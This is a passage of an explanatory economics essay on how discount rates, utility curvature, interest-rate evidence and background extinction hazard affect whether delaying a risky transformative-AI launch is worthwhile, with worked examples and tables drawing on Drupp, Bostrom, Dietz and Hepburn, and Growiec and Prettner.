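In 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting in a leading economics journal since 2000. They asked for a single worldwide value that an international organisation could use for projects lasting more than a century. Of the economists surveyed, 185 answered with numbers, and 180 gave a rate of pure time preference.

| Answers on pure time preference | Rate | Required risk reduction in the ten-year example |
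|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0% | Any reduction is enough |
| Median | 0.5% | 2.1 points |
| Mean | 1.1% | 4.7 points |
| Highest answer | 8% | No reduction is enough |

The mean is more than twice the median because a minority gave very high rates, while 38% of respondents chose a rate between 0% and 0.1%. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote of "a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero" rate, but Drupp and colleagues say their results don't confirm that consensus. The standard deviation was about 1.5 percentage points, so disagreement among specialists is enough by itself to reverse the verdict on a ten-year delay.

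The survey has limits as a guide to ethics. Some of the people it counted as experts were co-authors who knew little about discounting, and by leaving out lower-ranked journals it probably under-represented poorer countries. Respondents' answers also didn't fit the simple Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's answers into it, the average result was 3.5%, but the same people recommended an average consumption discount rate of 2.3%. Many wanted adjustments for uncertainty or environmental scarcity, which the formula leaves out. An appraiser who builds a consumption rate from the survey's median for pure time preference may therefore get a number that few respondents would endorse.

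Respondents agreed much more about the final rate for money, with more than three-quarters finding 2% acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers and found strong support for 2% among them too. The sample was small, at 29 people according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Agreement on 2% for money also doesn't settle the rate for welfare. With growth of 1.7%, one person can reach 2% by combining a curvature of 1 with pure time preference of 0.3%, and another by combining a curvature of 0.5 with 1.15%. To justify a ten-year delay, the first person needs it to remove 1.2 percentage points of launch risk, while the second needs it to remove 4.9.

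### A rate of zero and the very long future

If the future never ends, a rate of exactly zero gives infinite expected welfare whether we launch now, launch in ten years, or launch with a 99% chance of extinction. Adding up welfare therefore can't rank these options. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that anyone who ranks endless streams of welfare in a way that meets a few mild-looking conditions must give earlier welfare at least some extra weight. Drupp and colleagues cite him among those who have argued for a positive rate.

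Ramsey had avoided the problem by adding up shortfalls instead of totals. He assumed a highest attainable level of welfare, which he called "Bliss", and measured how far each year fell below it. If society eventually gets close enough to Bliss, the sum of the shortfalls is finite, and the best policy minimizes that sum.

Applied to AI, this method implies that any reduction in launch risk, however small, outweighs any delay that eventually ends. If the good outcome is two units a year forever, a ten-year wait adds a shortfall of ten units, while extinction adds a shortfall of two units every year from then on. Ramsey didn't face this extreme result because he assumed that no misfortune would ever destroy what people had saved.

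A long but finite future makes the comparison manageable. For example, if humanity lasts a million years, a ten-year wait at a zero rate breaks even when it lowers launch risk by 0.0004 percentage points.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, works out what a zero rate implies if the future is as large as physics might allow, starting with the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars. He estimates that advanced technology could draw $10^{42}$ computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about $10^{17}$ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support $10^{38}$ human lives per century, so each second of delay in settling it loses roughly $10^{29}$ potential lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay still loses more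 than $10^{13}$.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speeding up technology, because extinction would destroy this whole future and a delay would destroy only a small part of it. If the settled future lasts one billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that, or 10 million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he values the cut at more than 10 million. The huge number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies both sides equally.

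Bostrom adds that some discounting would not change his conclusion about the scale of the loss. The 10-million-year figure is much more sensitive to the discount rate. At a constant annual rate $\rho$, a delay of $D$ years reduces the future's present value by a fraction $1-e^{-\rho D}$, no matter how many galaxies people would settle. If welfare before settlement is negligible by comparison, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of about $0.01/\rho$ years, which is ten years at 0.1% and one year at 1%. The delay reaches 10 million years only if the rate is no higher than about one ten-millionth of a percent.

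He also limits the argument to people who want to maximise total welfare, because speed matters much more if only people already alive count, as in the earlier calculation.

In online debates about pausing AI, some opponents of a pause see the 10-million-year figure as a sign that something has gone wrong. They argue that even someone with no pure time preference should discount distant gains slightly, for the practical reason that longer-range predictions are less reliable. One of them would refuse a five-year delay that lowered extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider one that lowered it by ten points. The ten-year example, shortened to five years, supports both judgments. The 0.001-point reduction doesn't justify the delay at any discount rate above 0.0005%, while removing all ten points of launch risk justifies it at any rate up to about 4.5%. A very small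 practical discount is therefore enough to reject the trades that critics find absurd, without ruling out a delay that makes AI much safer.

Other participants reply that a fixed yearly rate is a bad model of ignorance. At a rate of 0.5%, someone living 10,000 years ago should have sacrificed the entire lives of everyone now on Earth to give one contemporary an extra hundredth of a second of life. Uncertainty about the future can't explain giving later lives so little weight. These participants would put the uncertainty into the probabilities of particular outcomes, as Parfit recommends. Brody and Hughston (2013), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, similarly argue that the chance of a calamity preventing a project's benefits belongs in the estimate of those benefits, separate from any preference about time.

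In practice, nobody can list every outcome and give it a probability. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* therefore defends a positive rate as an allowance for outcomes outside the appraiser's model. It predicts that such rates will be lower, under most assumptions, than those inferred from people's behaviour. This is a fair reason for a small positive rate, provided the appraiser can name the kind of failure the rate allows for and has not already counted it elsewhere.

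Uncertainty about the future lowers the value of preventing extinction only when it makes the future that would be saved more likely to be short or bad. If life in the year 5000 might be much better or much worse than expected, its average value may stay the same. Even when uncertainty does lower the value, the effect can be modest. Suppose there is an even chance that something else destroys humanity soon after a safe launch, and that otherwise humanity lasts a million years. At a zero discount rate, this doubles the risk reduction needed to justify a ten-year wait, from 0.0004 to 0.0008 percentage points. A 1% rate would instead raise it to 4.2 points, because it weights the distant future as if humanity were almost certain not to reach it.

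## Adjusting for growth when AI itself changes growth

The Ramsey formula discounts future money more heavily because people will probably be richer. How much richer they will be depends on whether transformative AI is delayed, which is the decision being evaluated.

### The Ramsey formula step by step

Suppose consumption per person is $c_0$ today and grows at rate $g$, so that after $t$ years it is $c_t = c_0e^{gt}$. An extra dollar in year $t$ adds $u'(c_t)$ to welfare in that year, which counts for $e^{-\rho t}u'(c_t)$ today. An extra dollar now adds $u'(c_0)$. The weight on the future dollar is the ratio

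$$\frac{e^{-\rho t}\,u'(c_t)}{u'(c_0)}.$$

Economists usually assume that the benefit of an extra dollar falls as a fixed power of consumption, $u'(c) = c^{-\eta}$. Growth at rate $g$ then multiplies that benefit by $e^{-\eta g t}$ over $t$ years. Including pure time discounting at rate $\rho$, the weight becomes $e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$, so the consumption discount rate is $r = \rho + \eta g$.

With pure time preference of 1%, the formula gives these rates and weights:

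| Growth | Curvature (η) | Consumption discount rate | Weight on a dollar in 10 years | Weight on a dollar in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 3% | 74% | 22% |
| 2% | 2 | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| 10% | 1 | 11% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2 | 21% | 12% | 0.003% |

At a curvature of 2, a dollar in 50 years is worth about 3,000 times as much if growth stays at 2% rather than rising to 10%. Each weight is correct for valuing a small change to a future that is already known. Evaluating a delay is different because the decision helps determine which future occurs.

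### Why one rate cannot cover all the outcomes

The derivation multiplies an extra dollar by $u'(c_t)$, the slope of the utility curve at one level of consumption. This works well for what economists call a marginal project, such as a bridge or a hospital, which moves national consumption so little that the slope hardly changes.

Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, state the exact condition. Adding up discounted money gives the same verdict as adding up discounted welfare if

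$$u(c_t+\Delta_t) = u(c_t) + u'(c_t)\,\Delta_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the project's net benefit in year $t$. With a curvature of 1, a gain equal to 10% of consumption already breaks the condition slightly, and the money method overstates its welfare by about 5%. The error grows quickly with the size of the gain. The money method overstates a doubling of consumption by 44% and a hundredfold increase by a factor of more than 20.

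Dietz and Hepburn used DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, to value a programme that would hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. They took the discount rate from three growth paths: one without the programme, one with it, and an imaginary one in which emissions continue but do no harm. They compared each answer with the true change in welfare. With pure time preference of 1% and a curvature of 0.5, the money method was off by $25 trillion, or about 30% of the programme's true value. With a curvature of 1, two of the three growth paths made a worthwhile programme look like a loss. The true value in that case was close to zero, and Dietz and Hepburn warn against trusting such models on small differences.

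Dietz and Hepburn count 103 estimates of the value of cutting emissions in an earlier review, and 62 of them use a discount rate that doesn't account for the policy's effect on growth.

AI could change consumption far more than climate policy would. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10%, people would consume 7.4 times as much after 20 years as they do today, rather than 1.5 times as much. Under the utility function $7 - 1/c$, which Jones uses for a curvature of 2, the difference is worth 0.54 units of welfare in that year. Multiplying the extra consumption by marginal utility on the no-AI path gives 2.65 units, about five times the correct value. Using marginal utility on the AI path instead gives 0.11 units, about a fifth of the correct value.

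The errors are even larger over the whole future. At $\rho = 1\%$, faster growth adds 24 units to the present value of welfare, where one unit is a year of today's consumption valued at today's marginal utility. At a consumption discount rate of 5%, the rate from the no-AI path, the extra consumption has an infinite present value because it eventually grows at 10% a year. At 21%, the rate from the AI path, it is worth 3.8 units.

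Extinction has no consumption discount rate, since nobody would be left to receive a dollar. If an appraiser counts extinction as the loss of consumption on the no-AI path and applies that path's 5% rate, the loss is 33 units. The welfare people would have had on that path is worth 667 units, because being alive is worth much more than the money people spend.

### Welfare on each path

The remedy that Dietz and Hepburn recommend is to go back to welfare. For each possible future, the appraiser writes down consumption in every year, works out the welfare it produces, and discounts that welfare at $\rho$:

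$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,dt.$$

Years after extinction contribute zero. The appraiser then weights each future by its probability. Growth already enters through $c_t$, so adding $\eta g$ to the discount rate would count it twice.

Dietz and Hepburn finish by converting the result into money, as the one-off addition to today's consumption that would raise welfare by the same amount. For AI, such an addition may not exist. When utility is $7 - 1/c$, no amount of consumption can raise this year's welfare by more than one unit, while faster growth adds 24. It is better to report the welfare lost to a delay as a share of total welfare, or to report the reduction in launch risk that would justify the delay.

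### The ten-year example when wealth has a ceiling

At any curvature above 1, welfare has a ceiling, as in Jones's $7 - 1/c$. If a successful launch made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, and did nothing else, yearly welfare would rise only from 6 to 7. Putting that ratio into the earlier formula gives a required risk reduction of

$$\left(0.9-\tfrac{6}{7}\right)\left(e^{10\rho}-1\right).$$

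| Pure time preference | Required reduction if AI doubles welfare | Required reduction if AI raises welfare from 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 0.04 points |
| 1% | 4.2 points | 0.45 points |
| 2% | 8.9 points | 0.95 points |
| 3% | 14.0 points (impossible) | 1.5 points |

The risk reduction needed to justify a delay falls ninefold at every discount rate, as it did at 1%. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone offers an expected 6.3 units a year, hardly more than the 6 units people already have, so they lose very little by postponing it. At 3%, where the doubling version ruled out any ten-year delay, such a delay would now break even if it lowered launch risk from 10% to 8.5%.

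### The ten-year example with growth

The next version lets the benefits build up over time, since a launch wouldn't make anyone infinitely rich on the first day. Consumption grows at 2% a year before a successful launch and 10% a year after it. Jones uses these rates and describes the 10% as giving AI the benefit of the doubt. If the launch is delayed by ten years, consumption grows at 2% for that decade and at 10% afterwards. From then on, people have 55% less than they would have had after an immediate safe launch, which puts them eight years behind.

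At a curvature of 2, a safe launch today gives total welfare of

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left(7-e^{-0.1t}\right)dt = \frac{7}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho+0.1},$$

and a ten-year delay reduces this by

$$\left(1-e^{-10(\rho+0.02)}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\rho+0.02}-\frac{1}{\rho+0.1}\right).$$

The second bracket is the total welfare that faster growth would add, and the first is the share of that gain lost to the delay. At $\rho = 1\%$, total welfare is 690.9 units, of which faster growth adds 24.2. The delay loses 26% of that gain, or 6.3 units, which is 0.9% of total welfare.

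At a curvature of 1, a year's welfare is $6 + \ln c$, which has no ceiling. A safe launch today is worth

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}(6+0.1t)\,dt = \frac{6}{\rho}+\frac{0.1}{\rho^2},$$

and the delay costs $0.08\,(1-e^{-10\rho})/\rho^2$. At 1%, that is 76 units out of 1,600, or 4.8%.

| Pure time preference | Cost of delay, η = 2 | Required reduction, η = 2 | Cost of delay, η = 1 | Required reduction, η = 1 |
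|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.005 points | 0.75% | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 0.9% | none | 4.8% | 4.3 points |
| 2% | 1.6% | none | 6.6% | 5.9 points |
| 3% | 2.1% | none | 7.4% | 6.6 points |

The costs are shares of total welfare after a safe launch today. The required reductions again start from a launch risk of 10%.

The two curvatures give different results mainly because of what happens after the first few decades. In year 50, a person consumes 67 times as much as today on the delayed path and 148 times as much on the undelayed path. With a curvature of 2, that difference adds less than a hundredth of a unit of welfare, because welfare has a ceiling and both people are close to it. With a curvature of 1, it adds 0.8 units in year 50 and in every later year.

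At a curvature of 2 and a rate of 1% or more, the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the launch safer, because if the launch is going to kill everyone, people get ten more years first. At $\rho = 1\%$ those years are worth 58 units, and the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the expected gain is 5.8 units. This slightly exceeds the expected loss from slower growth, which is 90% of 6.3 units, or 5.7. A launch this dangerous is worse than never launching, whatever the date; launching today is worth 622 units, compared with 667 for never launching.

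The discount rate starts to matter again when the launch is fairly safe. If launch risk is 2% today, a ten-year wait must remove 0.8 percentage points of it to be worthwhile at $\rho = 1\%$, and 1.5 points at $\rho = 2\%$. At $\rho = 3\%$ it would have to remove 2.2 points, which is impossible because the total risk is only 2 points. An appraiser who believes in strongly curved utility can therefore ignore the dispute over time preference when launch risk is 10%, but not when it is 2%.

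Faster growth after launch makes little difference at the higher curvature. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI that goes well as technology that pushes world growth above 30% a year. Raising growth in the example from 10% to 30%, with $\rho = 1\%$, increases the required reduction from 0 to 0.2 points for a curvature of 2, and from 4.3 to 7.1 points for a curvature of 1.

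The results for a curvature of 1 depend on growth continuing for centuries. After 100 years at 10%, people would consume 22,000 times as much as today, and welfare would still be rising. If consumption stopped growing at about 400 times its present level, the required reduction at $\rho = 1\%$ would fall from 4.3 to 2.6 points, because the delayed economy would eventually catch up.

Higher curvature usually makes an appraisal less favourable to the future, because it raises the consumption discount rate and so gives less weight to benefits for richer descendants. In a decision about delay, it favours the future instead, because the cost of waiting is lost wealth and the benefit is survival. Dietz and Hepburn found a similar reversal in one climate case. When they doubled the model's estimate of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, the value of cutting emissions at first rose with curvature.

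### What the estimates of curvature rest on

Choosing a curvature of 2 instead of 1 changes the verdict more than choosing a time preference of 3% instead of 1%. Dietz and Hepburn report curvature values from 0.125 to 10. Studies of attitudes to inequality support values between 0.125 and 2, and a study of reported happiness found a value just above 1. Stern's climate review used 1, and several economists, including Weitzman and Dasgupta, later argued for values between 2 and 4.

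One reason for the spread is that the same symbol measures how much people dislike three things: uneven consumption over time, risk, and inequality between people. A person need not have the same value for all three, and an appraisal of a risky launch uses curvature to represent more than one of them at once.

Estimates of the first attitude alone vary widely. Chow and colleagues compare interest rates with expected growth and get values from 0.2 to 1, averaging 0.53. They also cite a study of how steps in British-style mortgage pricing affect borrowing, which implies a curvature of 10.

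With a curvature of 0.53 and 10% growth, yearly welfare grows at about 4.7% a year, so its present value is infinite if the rate of pure time preference is below that. Growiec and Prettner (2026) meet the same problem at a curvature of 0.7 in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In some of their cases, a planner who maximises total welfare would build AI at any extinction risk below 100%. They prefer curvatures above 1, which they say most empirical estimates support.

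The ceiling also depends on how much a year of life is worth. With 30% growth and time preference of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% at a curvature of 1, about 0.28% at 1.5, and roughly 0.001% at 2. The last two figures are low partly because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of welfare. Their results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's work. People that close to the ceiling have almost nothing to gain from growth. An appraiser who borrows a curvature from one paper therefore needs to check the value of life used with it.

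The estimates come from people with ordinary incomes, and there are no data on people 100 times richer than today's rich. The formula extends the estimates to such incomes, where nobody knows whether utility has a ceiling. New goods are the main reason to doubt that it does. A rich merchant in 1800 could buy more horses and candles, but could not buy antibiotics at any price. Chow and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's result that a steady arrival of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. If AI produces such goods, $7 - 1/c$ understates the loss from a delay.

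### Interest rates as evidence

The Ramsey formula links interest rates to growth, but Chow and colleagues explain why it is difficult to tell from bond markets whether AI is worth waiting for. Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer more to attract lenders, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise in both cases.

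In the formula, the chance of extinction adds to the rate just as impatience does. Suppose pure time preference is 1%, curvature is 1 and growth is 1%, which gives a real rate of 2%. The rate would rise to 7% if investors expected either growth of 6% or, with growth still at 1%, a 5% chance of extinction each year. If the danger comes from launching AI too early, the risk of extinction is a reason to delay, while the prospect of faster growth is a reason to launch sooner.

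Chow and colleagues have fairly good evidence on growth. Earlier researchers had to guess what inflation investors expected, often from past inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show the real rate directly, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. A one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so rates depend heavily on other factors.

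The evidence on extinction is indirect. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern a person's own death while others live on. For threats to everyone at once, Chow and colleagues have only tentative, conflicting correlations from surveys about nuclear war.

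Some critics reply that a person who expects human extinction should still plan for survival, since that is the only case in which savings or debts will matter. This is a reason not to spend everything, but a saver who thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to collect still needs a higher return than one who sees no such risk.

Low rates are just as hard to interpret. In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real rates over 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was a long way off or that markets were badly underestimating it. But rates could also be low, for example, because growth has become less certain and people are saving more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues give a version of the formula for uncertain growth. With a curvature of 2, it implies that rates would stay the same if expected growth rose from 2% to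 10% while the standard deviation of yearly growth rose from zero to about 28 percentage points.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. The kind of growth affects how much people lose from a delay. If AI mostly brings new goods that keep extra money valuable, interest rates need not rise, and people lose a great deal from a delay. Rates also need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, but then they lose almost nothing from a delay, because growth that lifts everyone equally makes nobody better off.

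The distribution of the gains from AI can raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households which are richer when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. Competition to be richer by then raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

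Recent data have made the simple reading harder to defend. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected general AI sooner. The simple theory would predict a rise if faster AI progress meant higher expected growth or a higher extinction risk.

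Andrews and Farboodi checked in several ways whether the pattern was a coincidence, including by comparing it with randomly chosen dates, and it mostly held. They are less sure what it means. In the standard model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because they assume a curvature of 2, so a one-point change in growth moves the rate as much as a two-point change in the chance of an extreme outcome.

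Andrews and Farboodi's "extreme outcome" covers both human extinction and an economy so abundant that nobody needs more money. A bond is worthless in either case, so its price can't be used to tell which one investors expect. They also discuss explanations in which expected growth rises while yields fall. AI might enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less, or it might strengthen the government's finances and make its debt safer. They conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right.

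This affects anyone who infers pure time preference from a market rate. In the earlier example, where AI doubles welfare, a market rate of 4.5% with a curvature of 1 and growth of 2% implied a time preference of 2.5%, which ruled out the ten-year delay. But if investors already expect 3% growth because of AI, time preference is only 1.5%, and a fall in launch risk of 6.5 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. An appraiser who assumed 2% growth would reject the delay because they mistook expected growth from AI for impatience.

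## Adding the chance that humanity does not survive the wait

In the ten-year example so far, only the launch can end humanity. This leaves out the extinction hazard ($h$), the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, does so first.

### How a hazard becomes a discount rate

If the hazard is constant, humanity's chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. A year of welfare $u$ at that date has a present value of $e^{-\rho t}u$ if people are alive to enjoy it, and zero otherwise. Its expected present value is therefore

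$$e^{-ht}\times e^{-\rho t}u = e^{-(\rho+h)t}u.$$

A constant yearly risk of extinction has exactly the same effect as a higher rate of pure time preference, but for a different reason. Someone who thinks that welfare in 2300 matters as much as welfare today should still give it less weight if there may be no people in 2300.

The standard example is Stern's climate review, which discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year solely to allow for extinction. The British Treasury's discount rate also includes an allowance for catastrophe. At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and an expected future of 1,000 years. With that risk and no pure time preference, a ten-year wait must lower launch risk by 0.4 percentage points, as in the earlier table for $\rho = 0.1\%$. An appraiser who mistakes Stern's 0.1% for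 impatience and adds another 0.1% for extinction doubles the required reduction to 0.8 points.

Nearly all of Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year would have to come from dangers that people create. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that humanity's natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. Forecasts that include human-made dangers vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament in which one group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the other at 6%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, those are about 0.013% and 0.08% a year.

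### Individual death and human extinction

Each person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out which of these risks belongs in the discount rate, assuming people have no other reason to discount. The table applies their results to an extinction hazard of 0.1% and an individual death rate of 2.5%, the rate in the earlier 8-billion example.

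| Whose welfare counts | Risks in the discount rate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person who cares only about themselves | Own death and extinction | 2.6% |
| A family line of constant size | Extinction | 0.1% |
| A society of constant size | Extinction | 0.1% in the long run |

A selfish person has no reason to care whether they die alone or with everyone else. In a family line or a society, births replace the people who die, so individual deaths don't make future welfare less likely, but extinction does because no one is left to have children. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's chance of being passed on. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths, and the gene's discount rate falls between the person's and society's.

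If the population grows, society's discount rate is the extinction hazard minus the population growth rate. With growth of 0.5% a year and a hazard of 0.1%, the rate is -0.4%, and total expected welfare is infinite unless there is another reason to discount. An appraiser who counts only people now alive has to account for individual mortality, as Bostrom's formula for the launch date does.

Neither risk explains how impatient people are in experiments. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which adults discounted the future by 33% a year on average, while economy-wide models typically use about 5%.

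The paradox in their title is that people who come to believe in a higher extinction hazard have less reason to prevent extinction. A higher hazard makes the distant future less likely, which lowers the value of protecting it. Suppose humanity has launched AI safely, yearly welfare is two units and $\rho = 0.1\%$. Lowering the hazard from 0.01% to zero is worth 182 units. The same cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth only 23 units if the hazard starts at 0.2%.

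Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe that a measure will succeed. Such people can lower their estimate of the hazard when they approve the measure, which makes the future more valuable again. This matters a lot for large measures, because removing the whole 0.2% hazard is worth 1,333 units, seven times as much as removing the whole 0.01% hazard. The paradox therefore applies to small cuts in a large danger, but not to eliminating it. The paradox also concerns perceived risk, and Growiec and Prettner call beliefs about human extinction speculative and subjective because it has never happened.

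The paradox does affect the value of a safer launch. With $\rho = 0.1\%$, removing each percentage point of launch risk is worth 18 units if the hazard after launch is 0.01%, but only 7 units if it is 0.2%.

### Keeping launch risk out of the discount rate

Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which comes from making a particular change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and creating superintelligence as an example of step risk. Launch risk ($p$) belongs outside the discount rate because humanity faces it once. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone lowers the expected value of every later year by the same 10%.

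It's easy to count this risk twice. Suppose an appraiser hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, converts this into a hazard of 1.05% a year, and adds it to the discount rate but also keeps launch risk at 10%. At $\rho = 0.1\%$, the reduction in launch risk needed to justify a ten-year wait rises from 0.4 to 4.9 points. The converted hazard also continues forever, so it implies a 65% chance of extinction over a century, although the appraiser believed in only a one-time 10% risk.

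The forecasts of total extinction risk by 2100 can lead to the same mistake, because they include the risk from AI. An appraiser has to subtract that risk before using them for the background hazard. A discount rate inferred from bond prices may have the same problem, since it already reflects any chance of extinction that investors expect.

Another error is to use a single hazard when the decision would change it. Putting a fixed $h$ in the discount rate assumes that engineered pandemics are as dangerous after a successful launch as before it. If AI would help people prevent them, the calculation needs separate hazards for the periods before and after launch.

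### When successful AI lowers the hazard

Let the hazard be $h_0$ before launch and $h_1$ after a successful launch. The required risk reduction is then

$$p_0-p_D=\left(1-p_0-\frac{u_0}{u_1}\cdot\frac{\rho+h_1}{\rho+h_0}\right)\left(e^{(\rho+h_0)D}-1\right).$$

If the two hazards are equal, this is the earlier formula with $\rho+h$ in place of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1\%$ and a hazard of 0.01% throughout, a ten-year wait must lower launch risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If the hazard is 0.2% before launch and 0.01% afterwards, the wait must lower launch risk by about 2.2 percentage points.

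The difference comes from the risk that humanity dies out before the launch. With a hazard of 0.2% a year, that risk is 2% over the decade of waiting. A delay that produces no new knowledge therefore loses about 39 units, compared with 8 when the hazard is 0.01% a year throughout.

The table gives the required reduction for other hazards, with $\rho = 0.1\%$ and launch risk starting at 10%.

| Yearly hazard before launch | Hazard never changes | A successful launch lowers it to 0.01% |
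|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.08% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.1% | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.2% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1% | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

A constant hazard raises the requirement less, because humanity faces the same yearly danger whether it launches AI now or later. If AI would lower the hazard, each year of waiting is another year without that protection. At a hazard of 1%, the wait would have to remove nearly all the launch risk.

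A low rate of pure time preference therefore isn't enough to keep the required cut in launch risk small. At $\rho = 1\%$, the same fall in the hazard from 0.2% to 0.01% raises the requirement to 6.1 points, compared with 4.3 if the hazard is 0.01% throughout. The increase is about 1.8 points at either discount rate. That raises the requirement by less than half at a rate of 1%, but it is a fivefold rise at 0.1%. Even with no time preference and no danger after launch, a pre-launch hazard of 0.2% means that ten years of waiting must remove 1.8 points of launch risk.

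A launch could also make the later world more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, includes a case in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, the hazard rises five times as fast. In this case, a high discount rate gives less weight to the later danger and to the later benefits of growth, so it both strengthens and weakens the case for launching.

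Suppose that in the ten-year example a successful launch doubled welfare but raised the hazard from 0.01% to 0.2%. At $\rho = 0.1\%$, launching now would be worth 600 units, less than the 909 units from never launching. An appraiser who counts AI's protection against other dangers should therefore also ask which new dangers it would bring.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the only aim is to reach a world with safe AI, and the benefits lost during the wait don't matter. If people launch in year $t$, when launch risk is $p(t)$, their chance of success is $e^{-ht}(1-p(t))$. Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as

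$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)}>h.$$

The left side is the yearly fall in launch risk divided by the chance that a launch would succeed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026) with this way of weighing safety against exposure.

If launch risk falls at a continuous rate $s$ a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches $h/(h+s)$. Starting from a launch risk of 10% and with $s = 10\%$, the rule gives these results:

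| Yearly hazard while waiting | Launch when launch risk falls to | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 16 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1 year |

Including the lost benefits and time preference would bring the launch forward. With a hazard of 0.1% before launch and 0.01% afterwards, and AI that doubles welfare, the risk at which launching becomes worthwhile rises from 1.0% to 1.4% at $\rho = 0.1\%$, and to 5.4% at $\rho = 1\%$.

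Binder's rule compares each moment only with the next, so following it can lead to launching too early if safety research stalls for a few years and then speeds up. The rule also implies that people should eventually launch however dangerous AI remains, because an annual extinction risk that never falls makes extinction certain if they wait forever. Someone who values the years of ordinary life before extinction need not accept this conclusion.

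A government may accept more launch risk than humanity should, because it cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. If it sees a 1% yearly chance that a war will destroy it, and thinks AI would protect it, then under the rule it would launch at a risk of 9.1%, even if humanity as a whole faces a hazard of only 0.1%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly compares these dangers. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Waiting would therefore make humanity safer unless another year without superintelligence adds more than about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. Binder's rule gives a threshold of 2%, because a disaster during the wait would remove only a 50% chance of success.

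Most of the dangers the report has numbers for are far below either threshold. It cites Toby Ord's estimates of one in 10,000 per century for all natural risks, and one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change. Together these come to about 0.002% a year. The strongest reason to hurry is technology that doesn't exist yet, such as advanced synthetic biology, which might let a small group kill everyone. If only AI were delayed, people would have to face such technology without AI's help.

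### Danger from the AI already in use

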